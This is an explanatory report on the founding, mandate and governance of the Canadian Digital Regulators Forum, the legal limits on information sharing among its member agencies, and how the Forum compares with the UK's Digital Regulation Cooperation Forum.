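# The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum: its founding, its mandate and its debt to the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

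## Who founded the Forum, and why

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum (CDRF) is a voluntary partnership of four Canadian federal agencies whose work touches digital markets and online platforms. Three of them founded it in June 2023: the Competition Bureau, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). The Copyright Board of Canada joined in August 2024. The members use the Forum to exchange information, do research together and learn from one another. The Forum does not make or enforce rules. Under its non-binding *Terms of Reference*, each agency remains accountable for its own mandate, so companies still deal with the Bureau on competition law and the OPC on privacy law.

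### What each founder can do to a digital company

The Competition Bureau is a law enforcement agency. Its head, the Commissioner of Competition, investigates breaches of the Competition Act, such as abuse of a dominant market position or deceptive marketing. The Bureau can obtain court orders for its investigations, and a company may settle and agree to pay a penalty. If the company does not settle, the Bureau must bring its case to the Competition Tribunal, a separate body that decides whether the company broke the law and what it must pay or change.

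The OPC has weaker powers. It oversees compliance with the Privacy Act, which covers federal departments, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how private companies collect, use and disclose personal information. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate a company and recommend changes, but cannot order them. To get a binding order, the Commissioner must apply to the Federal Court within a year of reporting the findings, according to the OPC's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026).

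In June 2026 the government tabled Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA. Stan's *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (2026) reported that the bill would also create a regulator able to fine companies C$25 million. That regulator would not be the OPC, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), and the law would probably not take effect until about 2030.

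The CRTC is the only one of the three founders that writes rules for companies. It is a tribunal that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications and decides matters after public hearings. The doctoral researcher Cramer explains in *Collaborative Oversight* that two 2023 laws, the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act, extended its mandate to online platforms. According to the CRTC's *Registration for online streaming services*, a service that earns C$10 million or more a year from broadcasting in Canada, alone or as part of a group, must register with the CRTC.

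The CRTC can also require payments, though the government can intervene. In May 2026 it announced that large streaming services would have to put 15% of their Canadian revenues into Canadian content, three times the earlier share. Within weeks the government told it to back down and promised C$600 million of public money instead, according to AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers like Netflix* (2026). The law professor Geist pointed out in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (2026) that five months after the reversal, the government still had not released the formal policy direction it had promised the CRTC.

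### One company, several regulators

All three founders deal with Google. In November 2024 the Competition Bureau (2024) took the company to the Tribunal over the software that auctions advertising space on websites. The Bureau alleges that Google tied its advertising tools together, gave them preferential access to advertising space and sometimes accepted losses on them to hurt rivals. It wants the Tribunal to make Google sell two of the tools, pay a penalty and stop the conduct. In the Competition Bureau's *Statement by Acting Commissioner of Competition* (2026), Jeanne Pratt welcomed the Tribunal's decision to dismiss Google's constitutional challenge. The main case continues.

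The privacy dispute began when a person complained that Google's search engine showed certain media articles about them in searches for their name. In August 2025, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) found that this violated PIPEDA. It recommended that Google de-list the articles, which would keep them online but remove them from the results of searches for the person's name. On 28 August 2026, the OPC announced that it had asked the Federal Court for an order to put its recommendations into effect.

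Google also owns YouTube. BetaKit's *Pick up the pace*, a news report on the Forum's founding, listed YouTube among the platforms that the streaming legislation would require to carry more Canadian content and help pay for it. When the CRTC decides whether a social media service is large enough to register, it counts subscription and advertising revenues but not what users earn from their own uploads. The CRTC also oversees Google's search engine, which appears in its *List of digital news intermediaries*, the register of platforms that have notified the Commission that the Online News Act applies to them.

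These disputes concern different Google products, so on their own they show only that a large company has many regulators. The case for cooperation is stronger when two agencies investigate the same conduct, as happened with Facebook. The Competition Bureau investigated whether Facebook had misled Canadians about the privacy of their information, and Facebook agreed to pay a penalty to settle the case. Meanwhile, the OPC investigated whether Facebook had its users' valid consent to disclose that information to outside apps, and found that it did not. Both agencies needed to understand what Facebook told its users and what it did with their data.

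Overlaps of this kind are not rare. In the Competition Bureau's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), a note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the agency listed four ways in which personal data can matter to a competition case:

- Companies may compete through their use of data, which bears on mergers and on abuse of dominance.
- A newcomer may need so much data that it cannot enter the market.
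- A company may mislead people about what it does with their data.
- Companies may use data to fix prices or collude in other ways.

Jasper Hau, a privacy investigator at the OPC, made the same point at a Toronto conference held by the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. He said the agencies often find themselves "looking at the same issues from different angles".

### The calls for a Canadian forum

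Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, set out the case for cooperation on 21 December 2021 in a submission to Senator Howard Wetston, who was consulting on the future of competition law. The submission, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Examining the Canadian Competition Act in the Digital Era* (2021), starts from the idea that privacy is part of a product's quality. When a market has few competitors, privacy protections tend to get worse, just as prices tend to rise, because customers have nowhere else to go. A dominant company could start tracking its users' habits for profit and lose few users.

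If that is right, a competition agency that looks only at prices and market shares will miss some of the harm. Therrien was responding to what he called the "traditionalist" view that competition agencies should leave privacy to the privacy regulator. He feared that agencies working this way would promote either competition or privacy at the other's expense.

He offered several examples of a better approach. In Colombia, a single agency handles competition, consumer protection and privacy. When its competition staff assessed a joint venture between the country's three largest banks, they consulted their privacy colleagues and included several privacy recommendations in their report. Singapore's competition agency had proposed to treat data protection as an aspect of quality when assessing mergers. The United Kingdom had the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which its competition,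 privacy and communications regulators founded in 2020 and its financial conduct regulator joined in 2021.

Therrien wanted legislative amendments that would enable or strengthen cooperation among all the regulators of digital markets. The British forum was one example among several, and he did not ask for a Canadian copy of it.

Six months later, two former regulators asked for a forum. Konrad von Finckenstein had headed both the CRTC and the Competition Bureau. Elizabeth Denham had been Assistant Privacy Commissioner of Canada and UK Information Commissioner. Between them they had held senior posts at all three agencies that would found the Canadian forum, and Denham had led one of the agencies that founded the British one. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, published their two short memos on 15 and 16 June 2022. They addressed both to "Canada's Digital Regulators" rather than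 to ministers, which fits their argument that the agencies could begin without waiting for Parliament.

Von Finckenstein and Denham (2022), in *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (I)*, observed that privacy, fair markets and content moderation had once been separate policy areas but now overlapped. Yet the agencies rarely worked together, because each had its own statute with its own powers and restrictions. Von Finckenstein and Denham expected resistance, since bureaucracies guard their mandates, so they proposed starting small. Regulators would develop joint approaches within existing law, and those that succeeded would show policy makers why a coordinated system was worth legislating for.

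The second memo, *Canada Needs Coherent Digital Regulation (II)* (von Finckenstein and Denham, 2022), called for "some sort of official assembly or council" and left its exact form open. Its members would work together to identify and assess the most pressing digital issues, and develop policies to deal with them. Many of the agencies' existing links were agreements between two agencies or with partners abroad. These let them share information as far as the law allowed, but made nobody responsible for steering a common approach. The DRCF had seconded staff and a chief executive to do this, and the memo ended by urging Canada to "emulate that model and adapt it to the Canadian context".

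The memos are less consistent on membership. Both name the OPC, the CRTC, the Competition Bureau and the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. But the second memo also suggests starting with "a narrow set" of regulators and gives financial regulators as an example of those that might join later. That order may have been modelled on the British forum, where finance joined second. Both memos still give financial supervision an eventual place in the forum.

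On 20 March 2023, Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor, wrote to the industry minister about reform of the Competition Act. In that submission, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) described the DRCF and the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, which four Australian agencies had formed a year earlier. The office added that it and the Competition Bureau had "expressed great interest" in something similar and had already held exploratory meetings.

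Dufresne's reasons were more practical than Therrien's. The two agencies' goals sometimes support each other. Data portability, the ability to move one's personal information between services, gives people more control and makes it easier to switch to a competitor. At other times the goals conflict. A company may use privacy as an excuse for shutting out rivals, and a competition agency that orders a company to share its data may expose the people the data describe. Dufresne thought such conflicts manageable if the agencies understood each other's concepts, which they often did not. Each agency's staff were unlikely to know what the other's terms meant, such as "relevant market" in competition law or "accountability" in privacy law.

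He also thought a forum could help with informal cooperation, such as shared research and advice. Joint investigations needed new legal powers, and he asked for those separately.

### The founding in June 2023

The heads of the three agencies established the Forum on 8 June 2023, eighty days after Dufresne's submission, and announced it the next day. The CRTC was a founder, although Dufresne had not mentioned it as a party to the exploratory meetings. None of the three agencies publicly explained how it came to join, but its new responsibilities for online platforms made it an obvious partner.

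In the Competition Bureau's announcement, *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum established to better serve Canadians* (2023), the agencies said that they would exchange best practices, conduct research and collaborate on matters of common interest. Their first topics would be artificial intelligence and data portability. Their general aim was to keep pace with rapid change in the digital economy.

Each agency head added a reason. Matthew Boswell, the Commissioner of Competition, wanted stronger relationships with the other two agencies and "a holistic understanding of emerging digital issues". Vicky Eatrides, who chairs the CRTC, spoke of giving Canadians what they need to benefit from the digital age and continuing to work with the other two agencies on solutions. Dufresne called it "critical that regulators collaborate across intersecting spheres" and hoped for a vibrant digital economy that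 respects the fundamental right to privacy. Only his remark comes close to the argument made over the previous eighteen months that the agencies' subjects had come to overlap.

The agencies do not mention the United Kingdom, the DRCF or any other foreign forum in the release. The only joint work they cite is enforcing Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL), which all three do. Someone who read only the release could think the Forum was a purely domestic idea.

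In its 2024 note to the OECD, the Competition Bureau wrote that the Forum's members "took inspiration from international counterparts" and gave the British and Australian forums as examples. Together with Dufresne's submission, written while the agencies were still exploring the idea, this establishes that foreign forums influenced the Canadian one. It is harder to tell how much the von Finckenstein and Denham memos did. Their main recommendation, a forum that works within existing law, matches the outcome, but Dufresne pointed to the foreign forums themselves as models, and the memos don't draw on Australia's.

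The OECD note also explains the members' motives more fully than the founding release does. Digital technology was bringing opportunities and regulatory problems, many of them outside any single agency's mandate, and the members preferred to learn about them together and early. They made AI their first-year priority because it was advancing quickly, could do good and harm, and mattered to each of them.

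### The Copyright Board joins

The founders allowed other Canadian agencies to join if every existing member agreed. The Copyright Board joined in August 2024, and the Forum announced this on 10 September. The Board is a tribunal and economic regulator whose main power over digital companies is setting the price of using other people's work. It sets tariffs for the use of copyrights that owners manage collectively, as when one society licenses the songs of many composers. It also settles individual disputes and licenses works whose owners nobody can find.

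In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Copyright Board of Canada joins Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* (2024), the members said the Board would broaden their perspective and bring expertise on changing business models and technologies. Boswell linked the Board's arrival to the Forum's plans to look further into AI policy issues. Nobody in the announcement explained how copyright relates to AI, but the obvious link is probably developers' use of protected works to train their models.

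Drew Olsen, the Board's vice-chair and chief executive, explained that it joined as it was finishing a modernization and working out how to both regulate the market for copyrights and help that market function. "We will not be able to do it alone," he said. The Board became the Forum's fourth member. Von Finckenstein and Denham had also named four members, but with the Superintendent of Financial Institutions instead of the Board.

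## What the Forum may do, and what the law stops it from sharing

The Forum's terms of reference describe it as "an informal means" of working together on digital markets and platforms. Drew Olsen of the Copyright Board signed the terms alongside the heads of the three founding agencies, and the four signatories can amend any part of them if they all agree.

### How the Forum runs

The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum can, by unanimous agreement, admit new members or invite another Canadian agency to particular meetings. For example, the Superintendent of Financial Institutions could join a discussion of banking apps without signing anything.

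The agency heads must unanimously choose one of themselves to chair the Forum for a year. The chair sets priorities, agendas and deadlines after consulting the other members. One employee of the chair's agency acts as the secretariat, organizing meetings and circulating documents. Each member also names a contact person. This arrangement is cheap and spreads the work around, but the secretariat moves with the chair, so someone new has to take over the files each year.

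Suppose the Copyright Board wants a joint study of how AI developers pay for the works they train on. The terms contain no step-by-step procedure, but the Board would probably start by raising the idea at a Forum meeting, as any member may. The core working group, made up of senior officials and other employees from all four agencies, would then discuss it. That should be fairly soon, since the group aims to meet every quarter. If the group liked the idea, it would recommend the study as part of a workplan.

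The heads have to confirm that workplan, and they meet only once or twice per fiscal year. Once they confirm it, the chair sets the deadlines and the agencies contribute research, staff time or training. If the members agree, the chair can also invite outsiders, perhaps a publishers' association or an AI company, to present or observe.

Nobody has to act on the study's findings. The Forum is neither a statutory body nor a corporation. It gives its members no formal advice or direction, and they do not intend its decisions to bind them. The Board could put its name to the study and still decide its next tariff case on other grounds. The other three agencies also could not force the Competition Bureau to take part.

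Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, chaired the Forum in its second year. He handed over to Vicky Eatrides of the CRTC in spring 2025, according to the Competition Bureau, which does not name the first chair. The first chair was probably Matthew Boswell, then Commissioner of Competition, since the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said in May 2024 that the role rotated among the three founders, and the other two held it after the first year.

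Eatrides's year as chair should have ended in spring 2026. The Bureau's page on the Forum listed no successor that June, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's page, *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*, listed no chair in August. She is the last chair the members have publicly identified, and she may still hold the post. According to *Federal regulators to examine AI impacts on competition, privacy and broadcasting* (Singh, 2026), the agencies' heads in May 2026 were Dufresne, Eatrides, Olsen and Jeanne Pratt, the interim Commissioner of Competition. If Boswell was the first chair, only Olsen's agency had not chaired the Forum by then.

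### What members can exchange freely

The law allows much of this work. Members can tell each other about proposals and upcoming initiatives, and share research, market analysis and non-confidential submissions to consultations. They can also lend each other staff, invite each other's employees to conferences, and work together when legislation on the digital economy changes. The Competition Bureau told the OECD in 2024 that current law does not prohibit it from collaborating informally with the OPC.

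Under the terms of reference, members may share enforcement information only "within their existing authorities", so the Forum gives them no new legal power. An OPC investigator who wants a document from the Bureau's files still needs permission under a statute.

If the Bureau and the OPC are both investigating an app, their staff can explain to each other what competition law and privacy law require of it, and they can swap published findings. But the evidence that would save them the most work is probably in the company's internal records. The confidentiality rules in each agency's own legislation determine whether it can show those records to the other.

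### The confidentiality rules

The Bureau's main restriction is section 29 of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (2019), in the wording that took effect in April 2019. It bars anyone who administers or enforces the Act, or used to, from revealing who supplied information under the Act or what the Bureau obtained through court orders and searches. They may not even reveal that two companies have notified the Bureau of a planned merger.

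There are two main exceptions. Staff may give the information to "a Canadian law enforcement agency", or communicate it to administer or enforce the Competition Act itself. A Bureau official told a parliamentary committee that the agency would share information only in these two cases, and gave a court filing as an example of enforcing the Act (openparliament.ca, 2017). The official added that the Bureau protects information in the same way whether a company volunteers it or is compelled to hand it over.

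The Bureau evidently does not consider the OPC a law enforcement agency, even though the OPC investigates breaches of federal law. It told the OECD that section 29 restricts what it can share with the OPC. Parliament's drafters seem to agree, since they have twice proposed a special exception to let the Bureau share with the OPC. A new exception would be unnecessary if the existing one for law enforcement agencies already covered the OPC.

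There are good reasons for the law to be strict. The Competition Bureau's *Information Bulletin on the Communication of Confidential Information Under the Competition Act* calls confidentiality fundamental to the agency's ability to do its job. A company that expected its documents to reach other regulators would hesitate to volunteer them. So the case for more sharing has to include some limit on what the receiving agency may do with the information.

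The OPC has a similar duty. Section 20 of PIPEDA bars the Privacy Commissioner and the Commissioner's staff from disclosing what they learn in their work under the Act, subject to listed exceptions. The OPC does, however, work closely with other privacy authorities. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Dufresne described investigating TikTok with his provincial counterparts and investigating a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe with his British counterpart. He has no equivalent power to investigate jointly with the Competition Bureau.

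The CRTC has more freedom to share information, at least with the Bureau. Under section 39 of the Government of Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993), a company that gives the CRTC trade secrets or other sensitive commercial information can designate it as confidential. The CRTC may still disclose that information to the Commissioner of Competition if the Commissioner asks for it and it is relevant to competition issues in a matter before the CRTC.

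However, the Commissioner may use it only to take part in that matter. If the Bureau found signs in those papers of an unlawful agreement between two phone companies, it could not use the papers to build its own case. Section 39 has no matching provision for the Privacy Commissioner. The CRTC can disclose confidential information more widely if it finds this to be in the public interest, but it must first consider interested parties' views.

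The CRTC can also refuse to help. In April 2019 the Bureau asked it to compel telecommunications companies to provide a large amount of detailed information. The CRTC declined, according to The Wire Report's *CRTC says no to Competition Bureau request for information* (2019), although it had just sent the companies its own questions covering many of the same topics. The Bureau had a legitimate interest in the answers, but the decision was the CRTC's, as it would be for a request made through the Forum.

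The rules for online platforms look similar. The Parliament of Canada's summary of the Online News Act mentions a framework for providing information to the Commissioner of Competition. According to openparliament.ca, an official told a committee that the bill's confidentiality mechanism followed those in the Broadcasting Act and the Telecommunications Act.

### The exception for spam

Parliament has clearly allowed all three founders to share information for one purpose, their joint enforcement of CASL, the anti-spam law. The CRTC deals with messages sent without consent, the Bureau with misleading claims in messages, and the OPC with software that harvests people's addresses. A single spam campaign can concern all three regulators, so the law would be hard to enforce if they could not compare evidence.

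Section 57 of CASL requires the agencies to consult each other and coordinate their work, to the extent they think appropriate. Section 58 lets each agency disclose information relevant to the others' anti-spam duties, and section 59 restricts how the recipient may use it. A matching exception in the Telecommunications Act lets the CRTC share even information that a company has designated as confidential.

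The three agencies also have a memorandum of understanding on how they cooperate under CASL, and the Forum's terms of reference provide that CASL enforcement will continue under that existing memorandum. The Forum therefore does not run the anti-spam work that the agencies cited when they announced the Forum, and the power to share evidence about spam does not extend to other investigations.

CASL shows that Parliament was willing to let these agencies exchange confidential information, with limits on its use, once they had a shared law to enforce. The obstacle in competition and privacy cases is that Parliament has not passed equivalent provisions.

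### Ashley Madison

The best-known example of the gap is the 2016 investigation of Ashley Madison, an adult dating website that had suffered a privacy breach, by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC). In its 2023 submission on competition reform, the OPC wrote that the case raised consumer protection and competition issues as well as privacy ones. A company that promises discretion and then loses its customers' data may have both failed to protect the data and misled customers about how safe they were.

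The OPC investigated jointly with Australia's privacy commissioner, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, cooperated. The OPC could share information with the FTC, but Canadian law did not allow it to share information with the Competition Bureau, which is responsible for enforcing Canada's law against misleading advertising.

This is only one case, and the OPC has not explained what the Bureau would have done with the information. It might have decided not to act. But the legal restriction applies regardless of the details of the case, and successive commissioners have complained about it. In April 2018 Therrien told a parliamentary committee that he could share information with the UK privacy office but not with the Bureau (openparliament.ca, 2018).

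Founding the Forum did not change this. Dufresne told a committee that he had "just launched" it with the Bureau and the CRTC, but that they could not collaborate in investigations, whereas he could do so with the FTC and with other countries. He called this "a gap that would be easily fixed," in testimony that openparliament.ca reproduces.

The Forum's members never claimed that it would fix the problem, so this is not a failure on its part.

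### Two bills that died

The government has tried to replace PIPEDA three times since 2020. Its first attempt, Bill C-11, would have let the OPC make agreements with the CRTC and the Bureau to publish research and develop procedures for disclosing information. The OPC said this did not go far enough, because it wanted to work with the two regulators on investigations and other compliance matters, as it already could with foreign authorities. The bill died in August 2021, when an election was called.

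Bill C-27 followed in June 2022. Under its section 118, the OPC could have disclosed information to the Bureau or the CRTC if the information was relevant to their powers, duties or functions and the OPC had first developed procedures for disclosing it. A new section 29.3 of the Competition Act would have let the Bureau share confidential information with the OPC. The two could then have exchanged evidence in a case like Ashley Madison.

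Asked about one of the government's privacy bills, Boswell said the Competition Bureau also viewed the bill's provisions for sharing information between the two agencies as positive, according to openparliament.ca.

But C-27 had two gaps, which the Bureau pointed out to the OECD. The bill would have improved information sharing between the OPC and the CRTC, and between the OPC and the Bureau. It would not have authorized the Bureau and the CRTC to share directly with each other, which would have left them with the narrow channel in the Telecommunications Act.

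The other gap concerned joint investigations. C-27 expressly allowed the OPC to work on compliance matters and investigate jointly with provincial and foreign privacy authorities, but it did not expressly allow the same with the Bureau or the CRTC. The OPC feared that a company under joint investigation could cite this difference to challenge the investigation in court. That worry seems reasonable, because a court may well conclude that Parliament deliberately left out a power it had spelled out elsewhere. The OPC proposed new wording for section 118 to remove the doubt.

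Parliament never settled the question, because C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A year later, Dufresne was still telling MPs that regulators should be able to share information when it helps them fulfil their mandates. He was testifying on Bill C-15, a budget bill that included a right to data portability, but that right would not let one regulator share its evidence with another.

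### The bill now before Parliament

The third attempt, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), goes further than C-27. Its section 80 would let the privacy regulator make agreements with the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition to coordinate their activities, including how they handle complaints that concern them both. They could also publish joint research and set up procedures for disclosing information. Matching amendments would let the CRTC and the Bureau make their own agreements with the privacy regulator, in the Bureau's case despite section 29.

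The bill also addresses the concern about confidentiality. An agency that received information from the privacy regulator would have to keep it confidential, use it only for the purpose the regulator disclosed it for, and get the regulator's express consent before passing it on. The regulator could not share some material at all, including what a company provides when it asks for advice on its privacy program. Companies would have a good reason not to ask for advice if the regulator could share what they provided.

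Section 80 does not mention joint investigations. However, the bill uses nearly the same language about coordination and complaints for agreements with provincial privacy authorities, and the OPC already investigates jointly with those. This gives joint investigations with the Bureau a firmer basis than C-27 did, though a company could still dispute that the bill permits them. These provisions connect the Bureau and the CRTC to the OPC, but not directly to each other.

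A larger complication for the Forum is that the new powers would go to the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, which would replace the OPC in the private sector and does not exist yet either. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a separate bill on online safety, would create it under a shorter name. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects to the transfer in *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), arguing that a commission appointed by Cabinet would be less independent than the Privacy Commissioner.

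Bill C-36 had reached second reading by the summer of 2026, but the House had not yet debated it at that stage, according to the Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill's progress, *C-36* (2026). Unless the bill passes and takes effect, the restrictions that applied to Ashley Madison remain. The Competition Bureau noted in *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) that it may share confidential information with domestic authorities "under certain circumstances", but an ordinary privacy investigation by the OPC is still not one of them.

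If both bills become law, the Bureau will be able to exchange evidence about private companies with the new commission. The commission would not be a member of the Forum and could join only if all four existing members agreed. The OPC would keep its seat and its oversight of federal departments.

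## How far the Forum follows the British model

Researchers often treat the Canadian Forum as an offshoot of the British one. Schlesinger and Kretschmer, in *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, write that other states have adopted the DRCF's "prototype", and they list Canada among the countries with "related models". Cramer describes such forums as an innovation that the UK started in 2020. The Netherlands followed in 2021, Ireland and Australia in 2022, and Canada in 2023. These dates don't show what the Canadian Forum's founders took from Britain. The best evidence of that is what they said and how they drafted their terms.

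### What the founders said and wrote

The founders' clearest public statement about foreign models is still the Competition Bureau's 2024 note to the OECD, which credits the British and Australian forums without saying that either mattered more. *Cross-regulatory collaboration*, a short web page on the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's partnerships, mentions no foreign model.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, has acknowledged the DRCF more explicitly. It has proposed a way for EU bodies to cooperate across their mandates and, according to the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), credited the DRCF by name with "indications of good practices".

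The wording of the two forums' terms is stronger evidence of British influence. The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), published nine months before the Canadian Forum began, describe the DRCF as "not a statutory or incorporated entity". The Canadian terms, as quoted by the lawyer Patterson in *Digital regulators forums* (2024), describe the Forum as "not a statutory or an incorporated body". In both texts, the forum "does not provide formal advice or direction" to its members, which "remain individually accountable" for their own work. Given this overlap, the Canadian drafters probably worked from the British text or another text that borrowed from it.

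The Forum's stated purpose looks closer to that of Australia's regulators than to the DRCF's. In the passages the Bureau quoted to the OECD, the DRCF aims to "deliver coherent approaches to digital regulation", while Australia's regulators aim to "share information about, and collaborate on" issues that cut across their work. The Canadian terms also include information sharing and collaboration. This resemblance is weaker evidence, since almost any group of regulators might describe itself that way, but it suggests that Canada combined a British legal form with aims closer to Australia's.

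### How the DRCF works

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom launched the DRCF on 1 July 2020, although its terms give June as the date it was established. The three already worked together in the wider UK Regulators Network, but they explained in their founding document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, that online platforms required closer cooperation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became the fourth member in April 2021.

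The DRCF's three goals are coherence between its members' rules, joint work on difficult problems, and better skills. Coherence is the most ambitious. Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project to change how advertisers track people in its Chrome browser, shows why the members care about coherence. Restricting other companies' tracking could protect privacy but also strengthen Google's own advertising business. Google made commitments to the CMA about the project, and the CMA and the ICO worked together to monitor them. Either agency working alone might have pushed Google towards a change that created a problem for the other.

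The DRCF has no more legal power over its members than the Canadian Forum has. The members' chief executives must agree unanimously on its strategy and workplan, but they cannot compel any regulator to act. They meet quarterly and elect one of themselves as chair for a year. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA handed the role to Sarah Cardell of the CMA for 2025/26.

Unlike the Canadian Forum, the DRCF has its own chief executive. The members announced Kate Jones's appointment in 2023 (DRCF, *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*), and the DRCF's website still listed her in the role in August 2026. She leads a core team drawn from the four member regulators. The team had 16 people in 2024/25, and experts from the regulators join it for particular projects.

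The members split the DRCF's budget equally. The ICO's share was £81,754 in 2022–23, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. At that rate, the four members' shares would total about £327,000, not counting the staff they lend. The ICO alone lent three people that year, so the salaries of lent staff probably exceeded the budget. The DRCF estimates that joint research on AI has since saved each member about £200,000, but its annual report does not show the calculation.

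Each April, the DRCF publishes a workplan and a report on the previous year. It consults the public before writing the workplan, and received 47 responses for its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), about half from industry and most of the rest from civil society and academics. For 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) has planned research into consumers' attitudes to the risks of AI, a review of regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a "Research Lab" to coordinate the members' research.

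The DRCF has long wanted a stronger legal basis for cooperation. The IAPP's *DRCF submits response on the future of the digital regulatory landscape* reported that an early submission asked the government to embed "coherence and cooperation in the statutory framework for digital services". Parliament has since partly done so through the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which includes provisions for the CMA to coordinate with other digital regulators. The CMA has signed memorandums of understanding with the other three members on how this will work, and the four meet regularly to discuss what the CMA should consider under its new powers.

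These provisions concern the regulators, not the DRCF, which still called itself a "non-statutory forum" in its 2025/26 workplan. Its members also planned to review the laws and practices that govern how they share information. So even with a chief executive and a permanent team, the British regulators had not settled the problem that Canada's regulators face.

The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator and a DRCF member, is becoming the Information Commission, with a board and an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). This reforms the regulator's governance but does not give the DRCF a statutory basis.

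### Advice for companies

The DRCF also deals directly with companies. In April 2024 it opened the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year, government-funded pilot. A business with an innovative product could get free, informal advice on a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators. One regulator led each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it. In one published case, a firm that used AI to help financial advisers needed to know about both FCA authorisation and data protection.

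The pilot was small and slow. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives these figures:

- The Hub received 30 applications. It gave 9 organisations full answers and helped another 11 in part.
- Answers took between 93 and 169 days, against a target of eight weeks.
- The pilot cost £1.27 million including preparation, or about £63,000 for each organisation it helped.

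That average slightly overstates the cost of the advice, because other companies could read the eight anonymised case studies and the regulators learned something too. Some applicants clearly benefited, including one that made the UK a priority market after getting its answer. Others did not know enough about the rules to frame a useful question, so the regulators first had to help them write one. Outside evaluators recommended that the Hub continue on a modestly larger scale, combined with services such as short projects on a single theme.

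The DRCF adopted the thematic approach in October 2025 with its Thematic Innovation Hub. The first theme was agentic AI, meaning systems that can decide and act without a person prompting each step. Regulators invited written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. According to the DRCF (2026), companies warned that these systems act faster than people can review them. They wanted consistent standards from the four regulators, with duties that depend on how much autonomy a system has and where a company uses it.

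This format reaches more companies than individual advice, but a company may leave without an answer about its own product. A planned online library of digital regulation may help with simpler questions. The DRCF received £800,000 to create it.

The Canadian Forum has no equivalent service, so a company whose product raises both privacy and competition questions has to approach the OPC and the Competition Bureau separately.

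### What Canada copied and what it left out

| | DRCF | Canadian Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Competition, privacy, communications and financial conduct regulators | Competition, privacy and communications regulators, and the Copyright Board |
| Legal basis | Voluntary, with no statutory powers | Voluntary, with no statutory powers |
| Leadership | One-year chair and a separate chief executive | One-year chair |
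| Staff | Core team of 16 in 2024/25, plus project experts | One employee of the chair's agency as secretariat, plus a working group of members' officials |
| Money | Annual budget, split equally | Members contribute research, staff time or training |
| Planning | Public consultation and a published annual workplan | Workplan that the agency heads confirm |
| Public reporting | Annual reports and a dedicated website | Notices on members' websites |
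| Services to companies | Advice pilot, themed events and a planned library | None |
| Stated aims | Coherent regulation, joint problem-solving and better skills | Information sharing, collaboration and greater capacity |

The Canadian founders most likely took the voluntary form from Britain, since the wording is nearly identical. The one-year term for the chair and the unanimity rule also match, though a small group of independent agencies could easily have chosen both without copying Britain.

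The choice of founding members is even weaker evidence of British influence. Competition, privacy and communications regulators founded both forums, but the three Canadian agencies were already enforcing the anti-spam law together and could have chosen each other without the DRCF's example.

The largest part of the British model that the Forum lacks is a permanent organisation. It has no counterpart to Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, whose job is to keep joint projects moving while the agency heads run their own agencies. Von Finckenstein and Denham had already pointed out that the DRCF had a chief executive and seconded staff. The Competition Bureau did not tell the OECD why the Forum's members went without them.

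Cost is a plausible reason, and agencies that guard their independence may also not want a strong central office. The Forum's youth is a weaker explanation. It turned three in June 2026. According to its *Annual Reports*, the DRCF had hired a chief executive by June 2022, within two years of its launch, and published two annual reports before its own third anniversary.

Canada also left out the British promise to industry that the DRCF's members should resolve tensions between their rules, offer companies clarity and reduce regulatory burdens "where appropriate". That promise gives the members a reason to publish joint positions. In March 2025, for example, the CMA and the ICO told AI developers that competition and data protection law could accommodate both open and closed releases of foundation models, large models that developers use to build other products.

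The Canadian terms instead say that members can "expand their regulatory capacities" and fulfil their own mandates better by cooperating. The reason is documented, at least for AI. The Bureau told the OECD that the members needed to understand the technology, its effects and the regulatory problems it raises before they could react efficiently. It makes sense for agencies at that stage to learn first, but they can do so entirely in private, whereas companies benefit from coherent rules only if someone tells them what the rules are.

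The Canadian forum's most distinctive feature is the Copyright Board's membership. Britain's Intellectual Property Office is not a DRCF member, though it attends a quarterly roundtable for 13 outside regulators. The Board's stated reasons for joining had little to do with Britain.

The clause on anti-spam enforcement is Canadian too, since it responds to domestic law.

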